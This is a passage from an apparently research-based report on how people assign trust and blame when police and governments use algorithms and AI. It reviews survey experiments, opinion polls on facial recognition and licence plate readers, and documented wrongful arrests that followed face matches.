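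Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish an algorithm more than a human analyst for the same bias. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared the algorithm with the analyst separately in the biased and unbiased groups and did not directly test whether the gap differed between those groups. Each combination of assessor and bias had only about 45 participants. Women made up 57% of the people who saw the algorithm and 35% of those who saw the analyst, but this imbalance is less worrying because Mok and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's answers.

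If the result holds for policing, a police force could lose more trust over software that wrongly flags mostly Black people than over an officer who does the same. But participants had no history with the credit analyst, and people who have been repeatedly stopped by police for no good reason may not give an officer the benefit of the doubt. The experiment was also a source comparison and never used the word "AI".

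In a Hungarian experiment, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025, *Trust in artificial intelligence*) asked 2,100 people about hypothetical decisions in medicine, hiring, transport and financial investment. The researchers randomly told participants either that humans were involved or that an AI-based system supported the decision. Participants trusted the decisions more when told that humans were involved, except in investment.

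None of the four tasks involved the police. The exception for investment fits what Langer and colleagues found about workplace decisions, where the effect of a system's name on trust and fairness depended on the task. The preference for humans was also weaker among Hungarians who understood AI well or worried little about privacy. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so this result doesn't establish that teaching people about it would make them trust it.

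### What opinion polls find

Ordinary polls show how many people accept a technology under the name the pollster chose, but they can't measure the effect of that name because they don't vary the wording at random. In January 2025, the UK Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Of those surveyed, 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. The report introduces facial recognition as an AI tool, but the question about support used the term "facial recognition technology".

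Support rose sharply with trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted them completely, 72% among those who trusted them somewhat, 46% among those who did not trust them very much and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. This 51-point gap is far larger than one would expect from changing a word or two, although people who trust the police also differ from those who don't in other ways, such as age.

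Among people with no trust at all in the police, 39% opposed the technology and nearly a third neither supported nor opposed it. The published results don't compare people the police had stopped or arrested with people who had no such contact. Trust is a rough stand-in for experience of policing, since someone can distrust the police because of a news story or a relative's arrest.

US opinion on automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) has recently been less favourable. The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* reports a survey of 1,435 adults in which 54.4% opposed police use in their community and 34.6% supported it. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) also found that a majority opposed police use of cameras made by Flock. An officer used Flock's system in the unconstitutional search that Koebler described. By the time of the Navigator survey,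 61% of Americans had heard about the cameras, after news stories that officers had misused them and used them to search for women travelling for abortions.

A YouGov survey of 20,000 people suggests that opinion turned quickly against Flock's license plate cameras. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that 46% opposed the cameras in their communities and 38% supported them, whereas a majority had been in favour a year earlier. The cameras' name didn't change in that year, so news about how police used them is a more likely reason for the shift than a change of label, though the polls can't prove it.

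Poll results also depend on what people are asked to approve. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reports that 54% of respondents opposed licence plate readers but nearly 60% favoured keeping existing programmes. At least one person in eight must have given both answers. A city council could cite the same poll to reject new cameras or to keep the ones it has.

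Biometric Update reports that about 60% of people polled in Scotland were comfortable with live facial recognition in scenarios that the police had written. When the police invited open comments, the feedback was that they should not use it. People who volunteer comments tend to have strong views, so their comments are a poor estimate of majority opinion. But a scenario about an obviously worthwhile use leaves out the uses that people fear.

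### Accurate software, distrusted police

People can think a system is accurate and still trust the police less for using it, without contradicting themselves. In *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, Ritchie and Gray compare their survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026 with one of 1,107 people across the UK in 2020. The share comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists stayed at nearly 80%, but the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%.

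If 80% are comfortable and 45% do not say they trust the police to use the technology responsibly, at least 25% are in both groups. Perhaps they want the police to catch wanted criminals but suspect that officers will also use the cameras on protesters or former partners. If so, better software would not resolve their concern, which is about how the police will use it.

The Home Office survey found a similar pattern when respondents chose their concerns from a list. Misuse or hacking worried 68%, while only 19% chose unreliable or inaccurate technology. However, 49% chose the risk of false identification, which is also a concern about accuracy. People may accept that the software is usually right but still fear being misidentified, so the 19% figure alone overstates public confidence in its accuracy.

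Differences by race show the same distinction. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 US adults.

| If police use of face recognition became widespread | Black adults | Hispanic adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing would become fairer | 22% | 40% | 36% |
| Police would definitely make more false arrests | 28% | 19% | 11% |
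| Police would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others | 48% | 37% | 18% |

In all three groups, more people were certain of unequal monitoring than of an increase in false arrests. The gap between Black and white adults was also larger for monitoring. An earlier Pew survey found a similar divide in trust, with 41% of Black respondents trusting law enforcement with facial recognition, compared with 61% of white respondents (Fortune, 2019).

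Software that is equally accurate for every group can still do more harm to one of them if the police use it more on that group. Suppose they scan 100,000 faces in one district and 10,000 in another of the same size, and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people in both. The first district will have about ten false alerts and the second about one. A resident of the first district who distrusts the cameras for this reason isn't misinformed about their accuracy. Ritchie and Gray are right that many people don't know how much the software has improved, but telling them would not address the complaint that the police scan one district more than another.

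Black Americans' support for the technology depended on how police would use it. Pew Research Center found that 40% of Black adults thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society, while 30% thought it would be a bad idea. Six in ten accepted scanning people at protests, about the same share as among white adults, but only 26% accepted scanning people as they walked down the street.

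### The people under the cameras

National polls about police cameras in high-crime areas mostly record the views of people who live elsewhere. The Home Office found that 79% of people thought live facial recognition always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. Only 37% accepted it on residential streets. Many of those who approved of the cameras in high-crime areas presumably don't live in one, so the cameras would affect them little. Residents may want the protection more than other people do, or may object more strongly to the constant checks, but it is impossible to tell which from a national average.

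Suppose 1% of the population lives in the neighbourhoods where police use the cameras most. A random sample of 3,920 people would include about 39 of them. If support were 64% in the rest of the country but only 20% in those neighbourhoods, the national figure would be less than half a percentage point below 64%. With 39 people, the margin of error for support in those neighbourhoods would be about 13 points at best.

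Larger minorities can also be hard to measure. The Home Office recruited extra people from ethnic minorities, but its sample included only 207 Black respondents. After allowing for the survey's weighting, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% in that group is about eight points. The sample was large enough to show that Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police use, but too small to reliably compare Black residents of London with those of Birmingham, or young Black men with their parents' generation.

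People who distrust the authorities may be less willing to answer a government survey. Forty percent of the people the Home Office invited took part. Weighting adjusted the sample for age, gender and region, but could not correct for distrust of the police among otherwise similar people.

In the same survey, 17% said they would consider avoiding an area with live facial recognition or spending less time there, and another 4% said they would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to give these answers. Someone who works next to a camera van can't easily avoid it. To find out what that person thinks, a police force would have to survey people on the streets where it parks the van.

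## Experiments on who is blamed when the advice was wrong

Critics of algorithms in government often argue that officials can avoid blame by deferring to a machine. If the critics are right, people should blame an official less for a mistake made on a machine's advice than for the same mistake made alone, and more for a mistake made by overruling the machine. To test both predictions, researchers need to keep the mistake the same and change only the advice that came before it.

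Surden, a legal scholar whom Ozer and colleagues quote, gives the example of a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the exact number the judge disregarded.

### A judge, an algorithm and a death

Ozer and colleagues used almost the same story. Participants read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge first hears from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or overrules a recommendation of prison. The judge's decision and the death are the same in every version. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

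The researchers combined two samples from 2021, designed to represent the US population, with 2,765 people in total. Participants blamed the judge who followed the algorithm more than the judge who decided alone, by about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale (9% of the scale). They also blamed the judge who overruled the algorithm more than the judge who decided alone, by about 0.5 points (6%).

Judges were blamed more when they followed the algorithm than when they decided alone, which contradicts the first half of the charge. They were also blamed more when they overruled it, which gives the second half some support. But advice raised blame by between 5% and 9% whether it came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both, and whether or not the judge took it. The differences between the sources of advice were not significant.

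Once a judge has a recommendation, they can only follow it or overrule it, so their incentive depends on the difference in blame between those two choices. People blamed the judge who overruled the algorithm slightly less than the one who followed it, though that difference could be chance. The sample and effect sizes imply a margin of error of about five percentage points, so overruling might attract at most about two points more blame than following. That penalty is too small to give a judge much reason to follow advice they think is wrong.

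Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. The advice did not affect whether they would vote for the judge in an election.

In March 2022, Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,423 people and three versions of the story, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overruled it. Both effects were in the same direction, but smaller and no longer statistically significant. Together, the three samples are stronger evidence that an algorithm does not shield a judge from blame than that it increases the blame.

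The 1,423 participants were the 39% who passed an attention check. In the first of the 2021 samples, 62% passed. The results describe people who read the story carefully. Someone who only sees a headline about a judge and an algorithm might react differently.

### Trust in experts and giving up one's own judgement

One explanation the 2022 study tested for its results was that people treat an algorithm like any other expert. When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference. Most participants did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm, which helps explain why the average effect was so small.

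The charge may therefore be true of part of the public. A judge might have some reason to fear overruling a risk score in a community that respects experts, but might even benefit from doing so elsewhere.

People may also have blamed the judge more because they felt the judge had given up a duty to decide. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and those who said this also blamed the judge more. Some wrote comments such as "they hold the office". In a statistical model, this belief accounted for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm on blame.

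The two-thirds figure is uncertain because the effect of following the algorithm was not significant in this sample, and there may be no effect for the belief to explain. Participants also gave this opinion after reading about the death, so some may have blamed the judge first and then decided that the judge should have thought harder. Ozer and colleagues warn that the result is not very robust.

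If the explanation is right, "I followed the software" could be a poor defence for a detective, who would be admitting to what people object to. But the experiment included no statement from the judge afterwards, so it can't show how people react to an excuse.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Other experiments have found that people do react less strongly when a machine is at fault. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. In the second, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener rated female applicants lower. Half the participants were told that the screener was a human resources specialist, and the rest that it was an algorithm described as a "self-learning AI system". Average outrage at the discrimination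 was 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm.

Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 against 75), and differences in this belief statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. The researchers recruited more people after finding no significant difference among the first 240 or so. This makes a false positive more likely, but five further experiments also found weaker outrage at the algorithm. In the largest, with 1,503 people in the UK, the difference was about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in the American study.

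The company did not clearly benefit. In the third study, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after learning about the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| After learning of it | 60 | 65 |

Outrage rose by 49 points for the company with the specialist and by 41 for the one with the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues emphasise this smaller rise. But the company with the algorithm still ended with at least as much outrage (the five-point difference was not significant), because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start. In the fourth study, participants compared two such companies side by side and were slightly less negative about the one with the algorithm (54 against 60). The direct comparison may have drawn attention to the difference between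 them.

People who are less outraged also don't always demand less of the company. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, those who read about a biased program were less outraged than those who read about a biased man. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women.

Two of the studies varied what participants read about the algorithm. Outrage was 5.83 out of 7 when its programmers had a reputation for sexism, almost the same as for a human specialist (5.85), and 4.96 when they had a reputation for supporting equality. A police force with a record of racist stops might therefore fail to reduce outrage by blaming its software, because people could see the force's prejudice in what the software did.

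In the other study, 737 people read that the algorithm was either "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions, or a tool that makes calculations. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Similarly, the labels in Leffrang and Mueller's experiments changed how people perceived algorithms but not their use of the algorithms' advice.

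### Anger, fault and legal liability

In their last study, Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men in the US and Canada whether the company should be liable in a lawsuit for intentional discrimination. Support for liability averaged 67 out of 100 when the specialist had discriminated and 49 when the algorithm had. The participants had just read that this type of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so support may have been lower for the algorithm simply because they thought it had no intentions.

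In a US survey experiment on decisions about jobs and unemployment, reported in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people judged decisions by algorithms more harshly than identical decisions by humans and were slightly more likely to take legal action over them. They saw the algorithms as more prone to error and less transparent, but not consistently as more biased.

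The two results are compatible, because someone can think a machine meant no harm and still want to sue over its mistake. Many complaints about false face matches are like this. A man jailed because of a false match may have no reason to think anyone disliked him, and his complaint is that the match was wrong and nobody checked it.

### What shapes blame for the maker, the user and the machine

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) studied how people distribute blame when an AI system makes a harmful decision. Across three studies, 1,153 people rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation that used it deserved, each on a separate seven-point scale. In the first study's scenario, an AI rejected a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital's AI decided that a patient was not an urgent case, and after a long wait the patient either got some medication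 or died.

The AI either gave no reason for its decision, gave an ordinary reason (such as a lack of experience) or gave a discriminatory one (such as Taylor being a woman). In these studies, an ordinary explanation made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the AI, the developer or the organisation, although some scholars hope that explanations will make it easier to hold people responsible for what machines do.

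A discriminatory explanation increased blame, mostly for the developer and less so for the organisation. Across the three studies, it had almost no effect on blame for the AI. Taylor's death increased blame for all three parties, but most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it could control, since the developer influences how the system decides and the hospital chooses whether to use it.

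If this holds for false face matches, evidence of racial bias in the software would hurt the seller most, while a long stay in jail would hurt the police force most. But in the story, no doctor or nurse at the hospital reviewed the AI's decision. A detective who reviewed a match could take blame that would otherwise go to the force.

Blame for the AI depended mainly on whether people thought a machine could be blamed. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' written reasons into categories. A statistical model explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI with these categories, but only 3% without them. This result is partly circular, because a person who writes "the system is to blame" has more or less repeated their rating. The more useful finding is that people who gave such reasons still blamed the organisation about as much as other people did, and the developer slightly more.

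All participants read about an AI, so these studies can't show whether people would have blamed the hospital more if a nurse had made the same decision.

### When the government is responsible

Studies of government errors have produced conflicting results. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens a story about an administrative error. Participants blamed the government less when an AI had made the decision, or had helped a human make it, than when a human had made it alone.

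Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Participants held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself. If the same is true of policing, a police force that buys its face search from a company may be blamed less for a false match than one that builds its own.

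The experiments may disagree because they were run in different countries or because they involved different kinds of mistake. Dutch participants may have remembered the childcare benefits scandal, and a government may have less of an excuse for discrimination than for an ordinary error. Researchers would have to run the same story in both countries to find out which difference matters.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked the related question of who should have to answer for an AI's decisions, and to whom. Their 978 Chinese participants imagined that a city office used an AI to calculate their welfare payment and that staff then confirmed the amount. The researchers varied who would have to explain and answer for mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the office staff who operated it) and who would hold them to account (political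 leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated how much they trusted the decision, how fair it was and whether they accepted it.

People trusted the arrangement most when the office staff had to answer for mistakes, and least when the AI did. On a seven-point scale, trust was about 0.3 points higher when the staff were responsible than when the developers were. Citizens were the most trusted overseers, ahead of political leaders by 0.12 points and experts by 0.18. The low rating for experts surprised the researchers, who suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government.

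These differences are small, perhaps because participants judged a plan for handling mistakes in a story where nothing goes wrong. They might feel more strongly after a real mistake. The preference for office staff also does not mean that people would blame staff most. Someone may want an official to explain an error because they can reach the official, but still think the developer caused it.

### Why the results can all hold

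Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what people were judging.

| Experiment | What people judged | Result when a machine was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues | The judge | Slightly more blame, or no clear difference |
| Bigman and colleagues | The discrimination | Less outrage |
| Bigman and colleagues | The company | No less outrage when rated alone; slightly less negative side by side |
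| Treyger and colleagues | The decision | Harsher judgements |
| Tao and colleagues | The government | Less blame |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | The public body | No less responsibility |

People can be less angry about a machine's mistake and still fully blame the official who relied on it. In Bigman's stories, the machine replaces the person who might have been prejudiced, whereas in Ozer's the judge still makes the final decision. A police officer who arrests someone after a face match is more like the judge, so the weaker outrage at a biased algorithm may not reduce the blame on the officer much. The Chinese and Dutch experiments, which both asked about the government, do conflict.

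People can also blame an algorithm without blaming the person who followed it any less. Suppose they rate the blame of a judge who decided alone at 7 out of 10. If the judge followed an algorithm, they might give the judge 7 and the algorithm 5. The judge's share of the total falls from 100% to 58%, although people blame the judge just as much. An experiment that made participants divide 100 points between the two would make this look like a drop in blame for the judge. For the same reason, a jury that has to divide the fault for a wrongful arrest in percentages might assign a smaller share to an officer who followed an algorithm.

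An organisation can also use the people around a machine to deflect blame from it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used a faulty AI tool to deny care to elderly patients. The company answered that human reviewers had made all the decisions and the tool was only a guide. Organisations are usually accused of blaming the machine, but this defence is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone, in which people absorb the blame for a system. A police force that says an officer always makes the final decision can likewise direct attention away from its choice of software.

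### Testing blame for a false face match

These experiments compare a machine with a person or with no machine, or they change what a machine does. None of them changes only the word "AI", and none involves a wrongful arrest. Schiff and colleagues set their experiment in policing, but they measured trust and support instead of blame.

The third study by Lima and colleagues comes closest to testing the label. The researchers told some participants that the hospital's AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This description had no significant effect on how much participants blamed the AI, the developer or the hospital. But it also barely changed how much control they thought the developer had, so the result is weak evidence that such descriptions don't matter. Candrian and Scherer's participants were more tolerant of errors by a self-learning "AI system",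 but the study measured their confidence in the system, not whom they blamed.

An experiment on false matches could use the same harm in every version, such as a detective arresting an innocent man who then spends ten days in jail. In one version, the detective follows a match from the software. In another, the detective has no software and thinks the man looks like the person on camera. In a third, the detective arrests him even though the software found no match. Comparing the versions would test how following the software and overriding it each affect blame.

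The researchers would then need to vary the software's name, calling it "AI", "an algorithm" or "a photo search", while keeping the description of how it works the same. They would also need to vary how easily the detective could have discovered the mistake. In one version, a phone call to the man's employer would have shown that he was at work, while in another nobody could have confirmed where he was. If the label "AI" excuses a detective, it may do so only when the mistake was hard to catch.

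Participants should rate the detective, the police force and the seller separately, so that blaming one does not automatically reduce the blame left for the others. They could also say what they want to happen, such as compensation, discipline or an end to the software's use. Killoran and Park propose sorting people's complaints about AI by whether they express confusion about how the system works, a loss of human control or moral condemnation. They argue that each type indicates a different failure. Researchers could test this by checking whether complaints about lost control are more common when the detective could not overrule the software.

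Such an experiment would have to be large. The smallest effect that Ozer and colleagues found for advice was 0.16 of a standard deviation, and changing the system's name is unlikely to have a larger effect than adding an adviser. Researchers would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two names. They would need about 4,900 to detect an equally large difference in the label's effect between easy and hard checks. None of the experiments on blame described here had that many participants.

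### The blame that officials expect

An official chooses whether to follow a machine before anyone knows that it is wrong, so the choice is influenced by the blame the official expects. A judge who believes that the public will forgive a mistake if an algorithm recommended it may follow the algorithm, even if the public would not be forgiving. Ozer and colleagues show that this belief is probably mistaken in the scenario they used, but they did not ask any judges what they believed.

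Expected blame also depends on how likely a mistake is to become public. If an algorithm recommends jailing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit a crime if released, a judge who overrules it every time makes 20 mistakes that newspapers can report. A judge who follows it every time jails 80 people unnecessarily, but nobody can tell which 80. The second judge can expect less blame, even if the public judges each known mistake equally harshly. Ozer's experiment could not detect this incentive, because in every version the judge released the defendant and the mistake became public.

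This is a reason to jail people whatever the algorithm recommends, so it can't explain why judges in Kentucky became more lenient after lenient recommendations. The judges may have expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation, as Albright proposes, or, more simply, they may have thought it contained useful information about the defendant.

Following a wrong face match may be a more visible mistake for a detective than ignoring a correct one, because an innocent man who is arrested can produce an alibi and sue, while an ignored match may only leave a case unsolved. Fear of blame could therefore make detectives more careful about matches, but only if they expect wrongful arrests to be discovered and to have consequences for them.

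Officials may also fear blame from people who do not resemble a national sample. The school therapist who would not go against an AI's suicide warning was worried about liability, so a survey showing that the public would forgive him might not change his mind. A detective may care most about a supervisor, who could ask why the detective ignored a match but never why he or she accepted one.

Researchers could measure these expectations by asking officers to predict how harshly the public, their supervisors and a court would judge a detective who followed a false match, and then comparing the predictions with those groups' actual answers. If the predictions were wrong, the researchers could tell a random half of the officers how the groups had really answered, and then count how many officers in each half accepted false matches. If fewer of the informed officers did, that would show that mistaken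 expectations about blame had caused some of the deference.

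## Wrongful arrests after a face match

Warrant applications, lawsuits and press conferences show how officers used a face match, which checks they skipped and what people said afterwards. Nobody outside the police knows how many arrests begin with a face search, so these sources can't show how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest. As with the Kentucky arrest, they also can't show what effect the word "AI" had.

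Most of these errors come to light because the arrested person can prove they were somewhere else, and then sues or talks to a reporter. Someone who was home alone at the time of the crime may never be able to prove it. Officers can also leave the face search out of their paperwork, as the detective in the Cleveland murder case did. Some cases become harder to find after the person is cleared. A judge ordered the record of one Florida arrest described below erased, and prosecutors said another would be erased too. Erasing records protects innocent people, but it also removes evidence that the arrests happened.

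The public record leaves out cases in which detectives received a wrong candidate and ruled them out with a phone call. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether the skipped checks were typical. Much of the detail also comes from lawsuits, which contain the arrested person's account before a court has tested it.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank fraud

On 14 July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises her lawsuit. Cameras at several banks in the Fargo area had filmed a woman who used a fake ID. An investigator in nearby West Fargo searched for the face on the ID, and the software returned a photo from Lipps's social media as a potential lead. The software was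 Clearview AI, which searches more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media, according to the news site PPC Land.

The photo on a fake ID doesn't always show the person carrying it. If this one showed someone else, even a perfect face search would have led to the wrong woman. The police also had video of the woman at the banks, which was better evidence of who committed the fraud. Lipps's suit alleges that she differed from that woman in build, facial features and tattoos.

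Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, said his department took "additional investigative steps independent of AI" after the match. The suit alleges that Detective Lucas Heck asked for an arrest warrant without a thorough investigation or probable cause. PPC Land reports that nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before her arrest.

Bank records eventually cleared her by showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. According to a fundraising page verified by her lawyer and cited by the television network A&E, she got out after explaining this to a detective for five minutes.

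She was in jail from 14 July to 24 December 2025, according to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a law review essay that cites the *New York Times*. That is 163 days, or a little over five months, though some news reports say nearly six months or six months, and others say five. She was held in Tennessee until October and then in Fargo, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

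The face match led to Lipps's arrest, but it may not explain all 163 days she was held. According to her own complaint, she spent part of her time in Tennessee resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. By the time she was released, she had lost her home and car.

### Three arrests involving the Jacksonville sheriff's office

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the lead deputy in a child-sex sting in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested and interrogated a 38-year-old man, known publicly as Nick, for soliciting a child online, which he had not done. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy jumped to a conclusion based on face recognition instead of fully investigating the crime. The case cost Nick $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter.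 A judge later ordered the case erased, but at least one police report survived.

A lawsuit over an earlier arrest shows in more detail how a match from the same sheriff's office can lead to a warrant. The plaintiff, Robert Dillon, is the Fort Myers man whose plate-reader results police left out of a warrant application. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the investigation almost day by day.

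In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage as it played on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office later ran a face search, and Dillon's lawyers believe it used these photographs, in which the man's face is turned and partly in shadow. The sergeant told the investigator, Officer Scott O'Connell, that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

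The lawyers point out in the complaint that a 93% score measures how similar two photographs are on a scale chosen by the software's designers, not the chance that they show the same person. One database available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so even if only one innocent person in a million scored that high, a search could return dozens of them. The lawyers believe that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored.

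O'Connell compared the images himself the same day. By Dillon's account, O'Connell phoned him, said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and told him, "I'm convinced it's you." Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The complaint alleges that O'Connell never recorded this call in the case file.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure, but she had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, which would be strange for someone living 300 miles away. This was stronger evidence in Dillon's favor than the plate-reader results, since a car can easily pass through a county without a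 reader recording it.

Nobody worked on the case for the next six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application included the 93% figure and described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge could easily read the face match and the manager's identification as two separate pieces of evidence, although the manager saw Dillon's photograph only because of that match. The application left out the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Fort Myers, the phone call and the plate-reader results.

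The passages of the application quoted in the complaint refer to "a facial recognition program" and never use the word "AI". If anything in those passages made the match look stronger than it was, it was more likely the percentage than the system's label. The complaint, filed nearly two years after the judge signed the warrant, calls the system "artificial intelligence" in its first sentence.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. His arrest shows that phoning a suspect is a weak safeguard if the officer has already decided that the suspect is guilty.

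The third person was Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that a man bought a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park in 2025, and that software rated Richardson an 85% match to the seller on camera. Richardson's time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville, 400 miles away. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He told reporters he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

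Three public cases from one sheriff's office do not prove that it makes more mistakes than other agencies. Once one wrongful arrest becomes news, local reporters know what to look for, and other people who were wrongly arrested learn that it has happened to someone else. A police force in a town with no newspaper could have a worse record that nobody has noticed.

### Arrests that take years to surface

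New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search returned him as a possible match and they put him in a lineup. Vagle cites a headline describing a man with "almost zero resemblance" to the culprit. Face searches tend to put lookalikes into lineups, but that doesn't explain this mistake well if the headline is fair. The witness may have picked Williams because they assumed the police had the right man somewhere among the photographs. According to the ACLU's complaint, a witness picked the false match from a set of photographs in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

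Police in St Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case did not become public until January 2025, when the *Washington Post* published an investigation of arrests that followed face matches. Counts of wrongful arrests made before then would not have included his.

The complaint gives the dates of both the arrest and the first public report for six recent cases, including those of Gatlin, Williams and Lipps. The delay ranged from four months to nearly five years, and was longer than a year in three cases. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore probably not in any count yet.

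News reports often cite the ACLU's count of known US cases. Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, put it at seven or more in April 2024, and by the summer of 2026 it had reached 15, going back to 2019. The complaint names eight people whose cases became public between those dates, which accounts for the whole increase. It does not list Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man jailed in Kentucky, and Nick's case was reported later. Adding both would bring the total to at least 17.

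Other tallies differ. *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, from Tom's Hardware, called Lipps at least the ninth American wrongly arrested after a face match. The count depends on which cases the compilers know about and whether they include arrests where the match was only part of the evidence.

Dillon is white, but most of the people in the known cases are Black, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. This could be because the software makes more errors on Black faces, police search for Black suspects more often, or the databases contain more booking photos of Black people. Fifteen cases, found mostly through lawsuits and news reports, are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

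### What people call the cause

Descriptions of the same arrest can attribute it to different causes. Gall's headline, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (2026), attributes Lipps's detention to the software. Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026) does the same for Dillon's arrest. Payne's phrase "AI-powered bungling by Florida cops" mentions the software but blames the officers. McConvey's trade-press headline, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026), leaves out "AI" and faults the police.

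The term "AI error" is often inaccurate, because a face search that returns an innocent lookalike may have worked as designed. Zibolski said that Clearview had identified someone "with similar features to Angela Lipps", which may well have been true. The mistake came when somebody treated that similarity as an identification. The term is more accurate when the software gives a high score to a face that looks clearly different, or ranks the right person far down the list.

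Dillon's lawyers use both kinds of explanation in their complaint, which begins with an "error-prone" AI system and then describes "a cascade of investigative failures" by O'Connell. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), Wessler calls the search result "a possible match — a lead". A company that sells face search could say the same. Dillon's lawyers and such companies disagree about whether police can be trusted to treat the result as only a lead.

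The Fargo police changed their explanation within a week. At first they said there was more to the arrest than the software, according to MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026). Police chief Zibolski then acknowledged "a few errors", as quoted by Vagle, including reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency". According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), he had only just discovered, eight months after the arrest, that the match came from the other department's software and not from a state database.

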